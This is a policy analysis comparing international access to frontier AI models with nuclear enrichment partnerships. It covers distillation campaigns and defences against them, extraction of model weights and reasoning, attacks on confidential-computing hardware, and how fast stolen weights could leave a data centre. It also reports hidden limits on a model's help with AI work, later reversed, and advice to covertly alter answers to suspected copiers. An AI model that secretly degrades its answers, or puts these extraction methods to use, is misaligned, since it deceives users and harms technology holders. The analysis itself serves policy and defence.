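Belfield expects that a joint project would have to tell its members when a training run would take place, how long it would last, and how much computing and which datasets it would use. A list of datasets reveals much less than the recipe, which also covers how the laboratory filtered them, the proportions in which it mixed them and the order in which it used them in training. A member that contributed medical records, for example, would know what was in them but not necessarily how much they had improved the model.

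A test report that compares several versions of a model shows which changes helped and which failed, so a competitor can avoid repeating the failures. A score on an examination shows how capable the model is but reveals little about how the laboratory trained it. Partners that want to check the model's safety could test the finished version without seeing the comparisons.

A partner that can't see the code also has to trust the laboratory, because it can't easily tell whether the laboratory has kept a better version of the model for itself or trained the shared one to behave differently for certain users. Belfield discusses one safeguard, in which chips could start a large training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. This would give each partner a veto without showing it the methods, but the partner would still have to judge the run from the laboratory's description.

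### What a data-centre operator can infer

An operator that never opens a customer's files can still learn a good deal about a training run. The simplest calculation multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the time they spend on the job. If 16,000 H100s run for 72 days (6.2 million seconds) at 400 trillion useful operations a second each, the total is:

16,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (6.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ operations

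Belfield puts the power of the data centre that trained Llama 3 at 27 megawatts, or about 1.7 kilowatts for each of its roughly 16,000 chips, including the supporting equipment. An electricity company that saw a similar site drawing 54 megawatts could therefore guess that it contained about 32,000 such chips.

The operator may also notice how large the saved copies of the model are. If the weights take up 800 gigabytes and each uses two bytes, the model has about 400 billion of them. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token, a word or piece of a word, in the training data. The operator can then estimate the amount of data:

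(4 × 10²⁵) / (6 × 4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 17 trillion tokens

This works only for models that use all their weights for every token. Many large models use only some of their weights, so the operator would underestimate the amount of data unless it knew what proportion they use.

Network traffic can help show what kind of work the chips are doing. During ordinary training, the chips exchange large amounts of data with each other and little with the outside world. When a model serves the public, traffic rises and falls with its users' daily activity. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from their scores, is harder to identify because producing answers looks much like serving users. Job lengths also give clues. Many short runs before a long one suggest experiments, and a long run that stops early may have failed.

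None of this reveals which texts the laboratory used, how it scored the model's answers or what its code does. Similarly, the operator of a centrifuge plant can work out how well the machines perform but not how to build one. A customer could also disguise its work by running useless calculations to keep its power use steady, but would have to pay for the wasted time.

The same limits make misuse hard to detect. An operator can see that a customer is training a large model but not whether the model is meant to design drugs or weapons. Sastry and colleagues warn that even an inspection to count chips might reveal other secrets, and that with current techniques, monitoring the calculations themselves is probably too intrusive for use between countries. Belfield describes a less intrusive check, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that answers late may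 be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

### How methods leave with people and papers

Careful rules for the data centre cannot protect methods that the laboratory publishes. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, became available to everyone when Google researchers described it in a 2017 paper. According to Sastry and colleagues, its inventors used about as much data and computing power as earlier researchers had. A partner given computing time can therefore start from decades of published work, and the laboratory can protect only what it has learned since it stopped publishing.

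Staff are harder to control than papers. A joint project would want researchers from its partner countries, who would learn which ideas worked and which failed, and could take much of this knowledge home without copying a file. Centrifuge engineers can do the same, but their new employer still needs a factory to make the machines. A returning AI researcher may need only colleagues, data and enough computing time, which the partner country may already have. Some of the skill needed to keep a very large training run going comes from practice, so one person probably could not bring back everything.

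Belfield writes that strong protection against spies would require staff to answer intrusive questions about their finances and private lives and get permission to travel to some scientific conferences. They might also need a particular citizenship and have to work in cramped, windowless rooms without their own phones or ordinary office software. He expects such rules to slow research and make it harder to recruit and keep staff. The rules would also exclude some of the foreign researchers whose skills are a reason to have partners.

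The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had both problems. Britain and Canada gave the American project research and scientists, but the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. Klaus Fuchs, one of the scientists from Britain, was spying for the Soviet Union. The other British scientists kept what they had learned when the United States ended cooperation, and some of them helped Britain test its own bomb in 1952.

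## Giving partners a model's answers but not its weights

A partner that only wants to use a capable model can get hosted access instead of training one. This resembles the arrangement at Angarsk, whose shareholders receive enriched uranium from a plant that Russia keeps. But a partner can use the hosted model's answers to train a model of its own, so hosted access protects the underlying technology less well than the Angarsk arrangement does.

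### What each side sees

Suppose a ministry asks a hosted model to check a draft budget. The ministry's software bundles the question with the documents and any standing instructions, encrypts the bundle and sends it to the technology holder. The holder's servers decrypt it, check the account and run the text through classifiers, smaller programs that look for forbidden uses. The model then generates long reasoning and then an answer. The servers return the answer, usually with a summary of the reasoning, and keep or delete the record as the contract requires.

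The ministry sees the answer, the summary, the time it took and the bill. It doesn't see the weights, the full reasoning or any instructions the technology holder has added. The technology holder can see everything the ministry sends, because encryption protects a query only on its way to the servers.

Answering partners' questions gives an AI company far more information about them than Angarsk has about its shareholders, who reveal little beyond how much enriched uranium they want and when. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes several Chinese AI companies that secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic could therefore read a surveillance file on one person, drawn from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, and working login details for a Russian government database. It described both publicly,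 and it says that it shares intelligence with authorities where appropriate. A partner government has to assume that its questions could reach the AI company's government.

The partner can't have complete privacy if the technology holder is also supposed to detect copying. The partner could ask the technology holder to delete every query after answering it, but Anthropic argues that it needs some stored data to identify misuse, and lists abuse of such zero-retention arrangements among the ways that state-linked researchers evaded its controls.

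### How answers can train another model

A buyer can learn more from a model's answers than from enriched uranium, which it could study for years without learning how to make a centrifuge rotor. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time. After enough examples, the student solves similar problems in ways similar to the teacher's.

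AI companies often distill their own models. Google, for instance, makes its fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. The companies object when a competitor distills their models without permission.

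The reasoning is especially useful to a copier because it shows how the teacher reached an answer. A student trained on it can improve further through reinforcement learning on its own attempts. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that small models did best on mathematics with both kinds of training. Distillation increased the range of problems a student could solve given many attempts, and reinforcement learning then taught it to solve them more reliably.

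A partner that isn't allowed to see the technology holder's methods can also use the holder's hosted model to help develop methods of its own, without any distillation. Anthropic found that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had used Claude to help build its reinforcement-learning environments and to research model designs. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, used Claude to score and filter training data.

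### How much copying the laboratories report

In early 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying its models' reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed over 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. That same month, Google described a case involving only 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

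Anthropic's September report gives much higher numbers:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Some of the increase since February may be due to better detection.

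Copiers can also use a model's answers to other people's queries. Proxy services that give Chinese users access to Claude often save the conversations, and Anthropic found that SenseTime had bought such transcripts from data vendors. MiniMax ran its own proxy service through a shell company.

Anthropic can count requests and trace accounts, but it can't see any training done with the answers. It also has a commercial interest in how governments treat its competitors. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026) calls the company's figures allegations, even though SCSP, an American think tank, wants stronger protection.

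The US government has accepted the main charge. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, released a memorandum describing industrial-scale distillation, mainly from China. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six companies and calls distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". It advises American companies to detect suspicious use, share intelligence about it and alter the answers their models give to suspected copiers. China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

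Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with other evidence. It says that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both models came out after that. It also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's report, published the same month, mentions only one distillation case involving Fable and attributes it to Zhipu. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, says he thinks Fable came out too late to have affected Kimi K3. He knows the training process well but does not have the agencies' intelligence.

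### How much ability the copies gain

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, is the best public example of what distillation can transfer. Its developer distilled it into smaller models, and *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares their scores. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 33.8%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the smallest model scored 83.9%, against R1's 97.3%. Distillation into a small model therefore seems to preserve narrow skills better than broad knowledge.

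Around 4 billion tokens of output were enough to distil R1. By comparison, Lambert's Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges in the February disclosure totalled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Lambert thought this much copied data could meaningfully improve a model, since his own team had fine-tuned Olmo 3 on about 20 billion tokens. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the same disclosure negligible.

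Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power. That probably would not close a tenfold gap in computing power, and the developer still has to do its own reinforcement learning. Lambert argues that distillation is becoming less important because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance.

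The security agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development therefore looks too strong. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and points to hacking, staff who change employers and the companies' own research. Kratsios's memorandum itself says the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes before they impose new restrictions.

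Even a modest gain in ability matters to a technology holder choosing partners if the student model lacks the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic says its protections against misuse do not carry over to a distilled model. In its own research, distillation helped student models acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. Unlike buyers of enriched uranium from Angarsk, partners who save a model's answers do not have to account for them to inspectors.

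### Whether queries can reveal the weights

A distilled student model has different weights from its teacher, even if the two often give the same answers. Recovering the teacher's weights through queries is a separate, much harder problem.

Nicholas Carlini and co-authors recovered a small part of some commercial models in 2024. A language model's last step turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but if the list has only 2,000 numbers, the scores can vary in only 2,000 independent ways. With enough scores, the researchers could work out the length of the list and recover the matrix that produces the scores, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. The attack cost less than $20 for each of two small OpenAI models. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make it harder.

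The final matrix is only a small part of a large model. Suppose a model has 400 billion weights, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an internal list of 16,000 numbers. Its final matrix would contain 1.6 billion weights, or 0.4% of the total. The attack also needs information about token scores, which a service can withhold with little inconvenience to most users.

Newer work has not come close to recovering the rest. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to recover the weights of attention, a central part of the transformer, but in a simplified setting that the paper says has no immediate implications. *Extraction meets Distillation* (October 2026) works with a simpler kind of network. Several steps of its method use internal signals or the true weights of earlier layers, which a customer would not have. The paper also warns that matching a model's answers does not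 prove that its weights have been recovered.

Hosted access currently protects the weights well, as long as nobody breaks into the servers. A thief who broke in could take the whole model at once. Toner puts the file size at several terabytes for today's leading models.

### How many answers a partner's share would provide

A technology holder might try to prevent distillation by giving each partner a fixed share of its capacity. The number of days the partner needs to collect N exchanges is:

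days = N / (s × C)

Here C is the number of exchanges the whole service handles in a day and s is the partner's share. If C is 100 million, a partner with 1% gets 1 million exchanges a day, and a partner with 10%, the size of Kazakhstan's stake in Angarsk, gets 10 million.

| Number of exchanges | Time with a 1% share | Time with a 10% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million (a typical fine-tuning set, by Lambert's estimate) | 1 day | 2.4 hours |
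| 16 million (the February disclosure) | 16 days | 1.6 days |
| 151 million (Alibaba, May to July) | 151 days | 15 days |

At Lambert's figure of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the partner with 1% would receive 10 to 25 billion tokens a day, several times the number used to distil R1. A service ten times as large would provide the same amounts in a tenth of the time.

A quota low enough to prevent copying would make the service nearly useless to a country. To keep the partner below 1 million exchanges a year, the technology holder could allow it only about 2,740 a day, enough for 274 civil servants to ask ten questions each. A country of 10 million people could easily use a million a day without trying to copy the model.

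A copier wants difficult problems and varied prompts as well as a large number of exchanges. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) therefore count both how many different prompts a copier has and how many queries it can send. This helps a technology holder distinguish a tax office that sends a million similar questions from a laboratory that sends a million different ones. It helps less with a national chatbot, whose users ask about many subjects. The trade in transcripts suggests that ordinary conversations are useful training data, which a partner could collect just by saving its citizens' questions and the model's answers.

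### What other limits cost an honest partner

**Identity checks** work best against users the provider doesn't know. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. A partner government would pass easily, but the technology holder still wouldn't know how it used the answers. The government's staff might also have to identify themselves to a foreign company. Copiers also use login keys stolen from legitimate customers, so an honest partner could have its account blocked because its keys were stolen.

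**Hiding a model's reasoning** protects it less than it seems to. Javaheri and colleagues gave a weak model a teacher model's answers and reasoning summaries, and asked it to write out the missing steps. After reinforcement learning, a student model trained on these reconstructions did about as well on mathematics as one trained on the full reasoning. The method worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers, although the students had only 3 billion weights and the researchers tested only mathematics. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek obtained the reasoning itself. Claude returned a coded reference to its reasoning with each answer, and the two companies got Claude to turn the reference back into text in a new session.

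A stricter service could also shorten its answers, since someone copying the model needs all the steps. But a mathematician who wants a proof needs them too, and an honest partner that sees only a summary has more trouble finding out why an answer is wrong.

**Altered wording** makes answers less useful for training by changing which tokens the model chooses. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested such defences against student models trained on the teacher's answers. A student that gave more weight to the most useful examples scored roughly 50% higher than one that treated all examples alike. The defences also slowed the teacher by a factor of at least 1.6, and the best existing one slowed it by a factor of 2.9. Javaheri and colleagues found that even a setting that cut the teacher's own performance by 30%, and so would give honest partners worse answers,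 did little harm to a student that went on to reinforcement learning.

**Blocking certain subjects** has worked better. Zhipu tried to copy Fable 5's cyber abilities but gave up because of the model's safeguards, then turned to models its staff thought had weaker ones. Such safeguards also hinder partners that want help defending their own networks. A technology holder could offer these partners a separate programme for vetted users.

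**Traffic monitoring** looks for patterns across many queries, since each query in a copying campaign may look innocent on its own. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) takes this approach. Monitoring is probably the most promising limit for a known partner, which has no need to hide among thousands of false accounts. But it requires the technology holder to study the partner's queries as a whole, and Toner warns that measures against distillation will probably also flag legitimate use.

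**Contract terms** can forbid the partner from training a competing model. AI companies have had such terms for years but, according to Interconnects, have taken no action against smaller developers. A government partner has more to lose than an anonymous account, because the technology holder knows whom to cut off. It would still be hard to prove that a new national model had been trained on saved answers. A broadly worded ban could also prevent harmless projects, such as a small model for a local language.

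### What assures the partner

Limits on the partner are only half of a hosting agreement, because the partner also has to trust a service that it can't inspect.

A cut-off would take effect immediately, because a ministry can't stockpile answers to questions it has not yet asked, whereas a power station can run for months on the fuel already in its reactor. Anthropic's measures against accounts in unsupported countries show how quickly a provider can withdraw access, and how a determined user gets round a cut-off by hiding behind proxies or changing suppliers. Chinese developers turned to Gemini after Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. A ministry that obeys the rules could not use false accounts and would feel the full effect.

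A partner could protect itself by negotiating a notice period and keeping a second supplier ready. An open-weight model that it runs itself would be a reasonable reserve. On an index that combines more than 50 tests, SCSP gives the open-weight Kimi K3 a score of 158 and Claude Fable 5 a score of 163. Switching would still mean retesting every system that depends on the model. The same problem arises, on a smaller scale, whenever a company retires an old version of its model.

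It is harder for a partner to ensure that it gets an equal version of the model. In 2026, the general public could buy access to Fable 5 but not to Anthropic's Mythos 5. A partner can negotiate over a difference that it knows about, but it may not notice if the service substitutes another model. Anthropic found that Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period while its customers believed that they were using Kimi. A technology holder could similarly give a partner a weaker model without telling it.

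When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it limited the model's usefulness for developing advanced AI, including work on training systems and chip design. According to the system card, the document that describes the model, these limits "will not be visible to the user". *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, by the programmer Simon Willison, drew attention to this passage. The methods included rewriting prompts and adjusting the model's internal calculations. A partner trying to build its own AI industry would have been affected, and might have concluded that the model was bad at the work.

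After strong criticism, Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic (2026) recorded the change in the system card on 11 June. It also apologised, and users now see a notice when a blocked request is passed to an older model, Opus 4.8. However, visible safeguards may be easier for copiers to probe, as WinBuzzer (2026) pointed out.

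Even visible diversions make it hard to tell how good a service is. In one set of independent tests, Fable 5 scored 22.0% overall, but 17.6% on the tasks that its safeguards passed to Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* notes that Anthropic can adjust the safeguards at any time, so any score may soon be out of date. A partner could keep a private set of test questions and run it every week, ideally from an ordinary customer's account as well as its own. This would reveal a general decline but would probably miss a change that affected only a few sensitive subjects.

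In September, three months after Anthropic's apology, the NSA, CISA and the FBI advised American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. This makes sense against a copier with thousands of fake accounts, who would respond to an open refusal by trying something else. It would damage a partnership, because legitimate heavy use can look like distillation, and a partner that knows its supplier may secretly worsen answers has reason to doubt all of them.

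A hosting agreement could instead require every refusal or change of model to be visible, and let the technology holder suspend the service openly if it suspects copying. Similarly, under the rules for the New Mexico enrichment plant, the United States may withhold a reading from Urenco but has to consult the European governments about it.

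## Placing protected weights in a partner's data centre

A technology holder can also run its model in the partner's country, on chips that the partner hosts and perhaps operates, while keeping the weights hidden. This is the AI counterpart of Georges Besse II, where Orano's staff run centrifuges they are not allowed to open. The partner keeps its data in its own country and does not depend on a cable to another continent. The technology holder takes on a new risk, because a complete copy of its model sits in a building that someone else controls.

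### How the chips hide the weights

A centrifuge keeps its secrets behind a metal casing. Weights are harder to enclose because the chips have to read them to produce an answer, and whoever administers an ordinary server can read what is in its memory. Confidential computing is hardware that keeps code and data encrypted against the owner of the machine on which they run. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has extended this protection from ordinary processors to its GPUs. A delivery of weights would go roughly like this:

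1. The technology holder encrypts the weights and sends the file to the data centre. The host's staff can store it and back it up, but they can't read it without the key.
2. The server starts in a protected mode. Its processor encrypts a region of memory with keys that the host's own operating system never has. The GPU checks its built-in software, generates keys of its own and closes itself to outside access, a sequence that *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) analyses.
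3. The processor and the GPU each sign a report of the hardware and software they are running. This is remote attestation. The signatures lead back to the manufacturers, so the technology holder can tell a genuine chip from an imitation.
4. The technology holder compares the reports with the software it has approved. If they match, it sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected region.
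5. The server decrypts the weights there and loads the model. It also encrypts what passes between the processor and the GPUs, and from one GPU to another.
6. Users send encrypted questions, and the model's answers go back to them encrypted.

The protection slows models only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a slowdown of less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion.

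The same arrangement can hide the partner's questions from the host's administrators and, if the approved software keeps no records, from the technology holder too. A ministry would then have privacy that ordinary hosted access can't provide. But the technology holder would no longer see the traffic patterns that reveal distillation, unless it ran its detection programs inside the protected region and the partner agreed to let it receive the results.

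Attestation shows which program is running but not whether the program is secure. If the approved software has a flaw that lets a carefully written query extract some of the weights, the software will still pass attestation.

Researchers also disagree about how well the weights are protected inside the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes them as protected the entire time, including in the GPU's memory. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the weights are unencrypted in that memory, because decrypting them at every use would be too slow, and are protected only by controls on who may read it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that memory is also unencrypted in Nvidia's older H100, but expects the Blackwell generation to encrypt it. That study had no Blackwell chip in protected mode to test, so *CloakLM*, which is newer and gives a technical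 reason, is somewhat more convincing. The difference matters little against a hacker, but could matter a great deal if the host has a laboratory that can read the memory hardware directly.

### What the host's physical possession changes

The designers of this hardware built it for a customer who rents a server from a large cloud company and fears hackers or a dishonest administrator. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that it is not designed to resist a physical attacker, so a customer has to judge the site's physical security separately from the attestation. When a foreign partner hosts the weights, the site's owner may be the party the technology holder wants to keep out.

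In 2025 researchers demonstrated Battering RAM, a physical attack that used a device costing about $50 and worked on Intel and AMD servers with an older type of memory. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers thought dishonest cloud employees, data-centre technicians, the police or someone who handled the memory before delivery might use such a device.

TEE.fail, which followed in October, worked on servers with the newer type of memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to CyberInsider. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025) wrote that the attack takes three minutes and requires physical access and control of the machine's operating system. A host that runs its own data centre already has both, which a burglar would have trouble getting.

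The TEE.fail attack also broke the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, SecurityWeek reported. This is worse for a technology holder than a leak from one server, because the holder relies on the attestation when releasing the key. If the host can forge an attestation, the holder may send the key to a machine with no protection.

Intel and AMD had known about Battering RAM since February 2025. Both replied that their products are not designed to withstand attacks requiring physical access, and they gave the same answer to TEE.fail. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD added that it did not plan a fix, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left the company's earlier position unchanged. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a real remedy would require changing the processor's encryption circuits, and concludes that waiting for this is not realistic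 as of 2026. The companies' position is reasonable for most of their customers, but it means that neither promises to keep secrets from the data centre's owner.

Some attacks don't need access to the building. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, cites a 2026 paper on a software-only attack against EPYC Milan, an older server processor. The attack extracts the secret behind the key that signs the processor's attestations. The paper's title begins "Insecure Despite Proven Updated", so a processor can apparently be unsafe even after proving that it has the latest updates.

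*TEE Anchor* points out that closely guarded data centres run by cloud companies are harder to attack physically, and proposes that an organisation vouch for a machine in addition to the chip's own signature. For weights in a partner's country, the host could not be in control of that organisation. The technology holder would then need the same methods as the enrichment industry, with cleared staff, escorted visitors and locked rooms. The encryption still helps, because an intruder can't just copy a file and needs time alone with a machine.

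### How much security the weights need

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published the best-known scale for the security of weights, which has five levels. A company at the third level can probably stop criminal groups and its own dishonest employees, but according to Belfield, no company had then reached it. The top two levels are for defending against attacks by states, and he thought companies might need help from intelligence agencies to reach them.

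Companies have tightened their security since then. Anthropic adopted a stricter standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, and began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. It intended the standard to stop criminals and most other attackers, but not a state that specifically targeted the company.

A partner government has the capabilities of a state and already has access to the site. If the technology holder trusts it completely, the weights need only the protection they have at home; otherwise they need something close to RAND's highest security level, in a building where the host's own employees may repair the cooling system. Even an honest host may have employees who work for a third country. A. Q. Khan, for example, was employed by a contractor in a friendly country.

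### How long a copy takes to leave

Weights take up a lot of space and answers take up very little, so a technology holder can slow down a thief without much inconvenience to users. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each makes a file of 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. The time it takes to send the file depends on the connection:

- at 10 megabits a second: (8 × 10¹²) / 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days
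- at 1 gigabit a second: (8 × 10¹²) / 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours

An answer of 1,000 tokens is about 4,000 bytes of text, so a line of 10 megabits a second could carry 27 million answers a day. A technology holder could therefore give a medium-sized country a useful text service through such a line. Stealing the model through it would take nine days and use its full capacity, which someone should notice. A thief who used only 1% of the capacity to avoid notice would need two and a half years, by which time the model would be out of date.

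Theft would be faster from services that produce images and video, because they need much faster connections. A thief could also shrink the file to half a byte per weight, which would halve the transfer time but make the model work slightly less well. But several of today's leading models are larger than a terabyte, and a 3-terabyte file would take four weeks to transfer at 10 megabits a second.

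This all assumes that the data must leave through the narrow line. The technology holder can enforce the limit at home because it owns the limiting equipment. In a partner's data centre, the limiter must sit between the protected servers and everything the host controls, in a room the host can't enter. Otherwise, the host can connect a faster cable. A host that has defeated the encryption could also carry the weights out on a disk. The limit therefore protects mainly against hackers and employees acting alone, and only weakly against the host itself.

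### A stolen file and an opened centrifuge

Someone who opens a stolen centrifuge still has to manufacture copies of it, and Iran took about 15 years to go from buying drawings to assembling cascades at Natanz. But a stolen weight file works as soon as it is on suitable hardware. A terabyte of weights fits in the memory of 13 H100 chips, at 80 gigabytes each, and running the model takes a few more for working space. A host with a large data centre has many thousands of such chips. The thief can also make as many copies as it likes, remove the model's safeguards and pass the file to others.

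Two things limit the damage if a host steals the weights. The host can modify the model, but it doesn't have the training methods, so it has not learned how to train a better one. Weights also lose their value much faster than centrifuge designs. Urenco's designs from the 1970s were still worth selling to Libya decades later, while a leading model may have a better successor within months.

Just as Russia sold China old centrifuge models, a technology holder could place only its previous AI model in the partner's data centre and serve the newest one from its home country. The partner would get a worse local service and would have to decide whether that is acceptable. This would limit the commercial damage from a theft, but a thief could still use the old model's dangerous abilities.

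### Who runs the data centres in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most advanced arrangements of this kind. Its leading AI company is G42, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser. American companies have so far run the most sensitive sites themselves, so these sites are more like the proposed Saudi enrichment plant, which would have an American crew, than like Georges Besse II.

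| | Microsoft's data centres | Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Microsoft | G42 builds the site and probably owns the chips |
| Operator | Microsoft | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Main users | UAE government, companies and public | OpenAI |
| State in late 2026 | In use | First 200 megawatts due by the end of the year |
| Leading models' weights on site | Implied by Microsoft's description | Not announced |

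Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that its licences had let it bring chips equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100s into the UAE, and that new licences allowed the equivalent of 60,400 more. It said it was using these chips to provide models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Chips need a model's weights to run it, which implies that the weights of some OpenAI and Anthropic models were in the UAE. Microsoft did not name the models or explain how it protects them. The case shows that American companies will allow a copy of a valuable model to be kept in a Gulf state, at least when an American company owns and runs the data centre.

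Stargate UAE is a much larger project in which the partner owns more. It is the 1-gigawatt first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. G42 builds it and OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to the official statement *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips. It projects that the first 200 megawatts will be working in December 2026, with the computing power of 253,000 H100s, but bases this on satellite images from November 2025.

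OpenAI has announced very little about security at Stargate UAE. *Introducing Stargate UAE* presents the project as the first partnership in OpenAI for Countries, a programme that initially aimed for ten. The company promised ChatGPT access for the whole country and service to users within 2,000 miles, but did not mention who would guard the machines or whether they would hold its best weights. OpenAI could hardly serve that many people locally without putting some model at the site.

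The partner may also become an investor in the technology holder. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) says that OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026 on energy, investment and government services, and that funds from the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. The Treaty of Cardiff keeps ETC's shareholders from that company's secrets, but no treaty does this for investors in OpenAI, so the protection of its secrets depends on the terms of each investment.

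### What American licences require

The US government controls these arrangements mainly through its export rules for chips. The licence that Microsoft received in September 2024 regulated the running of a site more closely than most. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Microsoft had to keep out staff from countries under an American arms embargo, anyone working for an organisation headquartered in China, and people or companies on certain American blacklists. Nobody could use the chips to train models for people from the embargoed countries. Entry to Tricastin is also restricted, but the rules there require clearance and a need to know, while Microsoft's licence excluded particular groups.

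Washington was slower to let Emirati companies have chips of their own. In October 2025 it approved exports only for American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. Later that year it allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each if they met what the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* called "rigorous security and reporting requirements". G42 said that its own compliance framework, the Regulated Technology Environment, would govern the chips and had American approval. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) called the official condition vague and urged the department to publish the requirements. The annexes to the enrichment treaties, by contrast, are public and list each duty.

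The United States then loosened its control. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule in effect since 10 July 2026, these groups can receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries

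Other companies in the country still need their own licence or approval. G42 and Core42 must apply again if they don't "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the rule does not define this phrase. The firm expects the rule to be the template if other Gulf states get similar treatment.

The rule sets no conditions on model weights. It governs who may own the chips and leaves the companies to protect whatever runs on them. Every enrichment plant agreement discussed above includes a promise of peaceful use, whereas this rule lists the host's armed forces as approved customers. Other American restrictions on dangerous end uses still apply, but a black box in the UAE would clearly not be civilian in the way that one at Tricastin is.

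The companies have made some promises to fill the gap. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies signed a binding agreement to meet or exceed American standards for cybersecurity, physical security, technology transfer and checks on customers. They drafted it in consultation with the American and Emirati governments, and Microsoft calls it the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The text isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers weights or what happens after a breach.

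### If the host or an enemy takes the building

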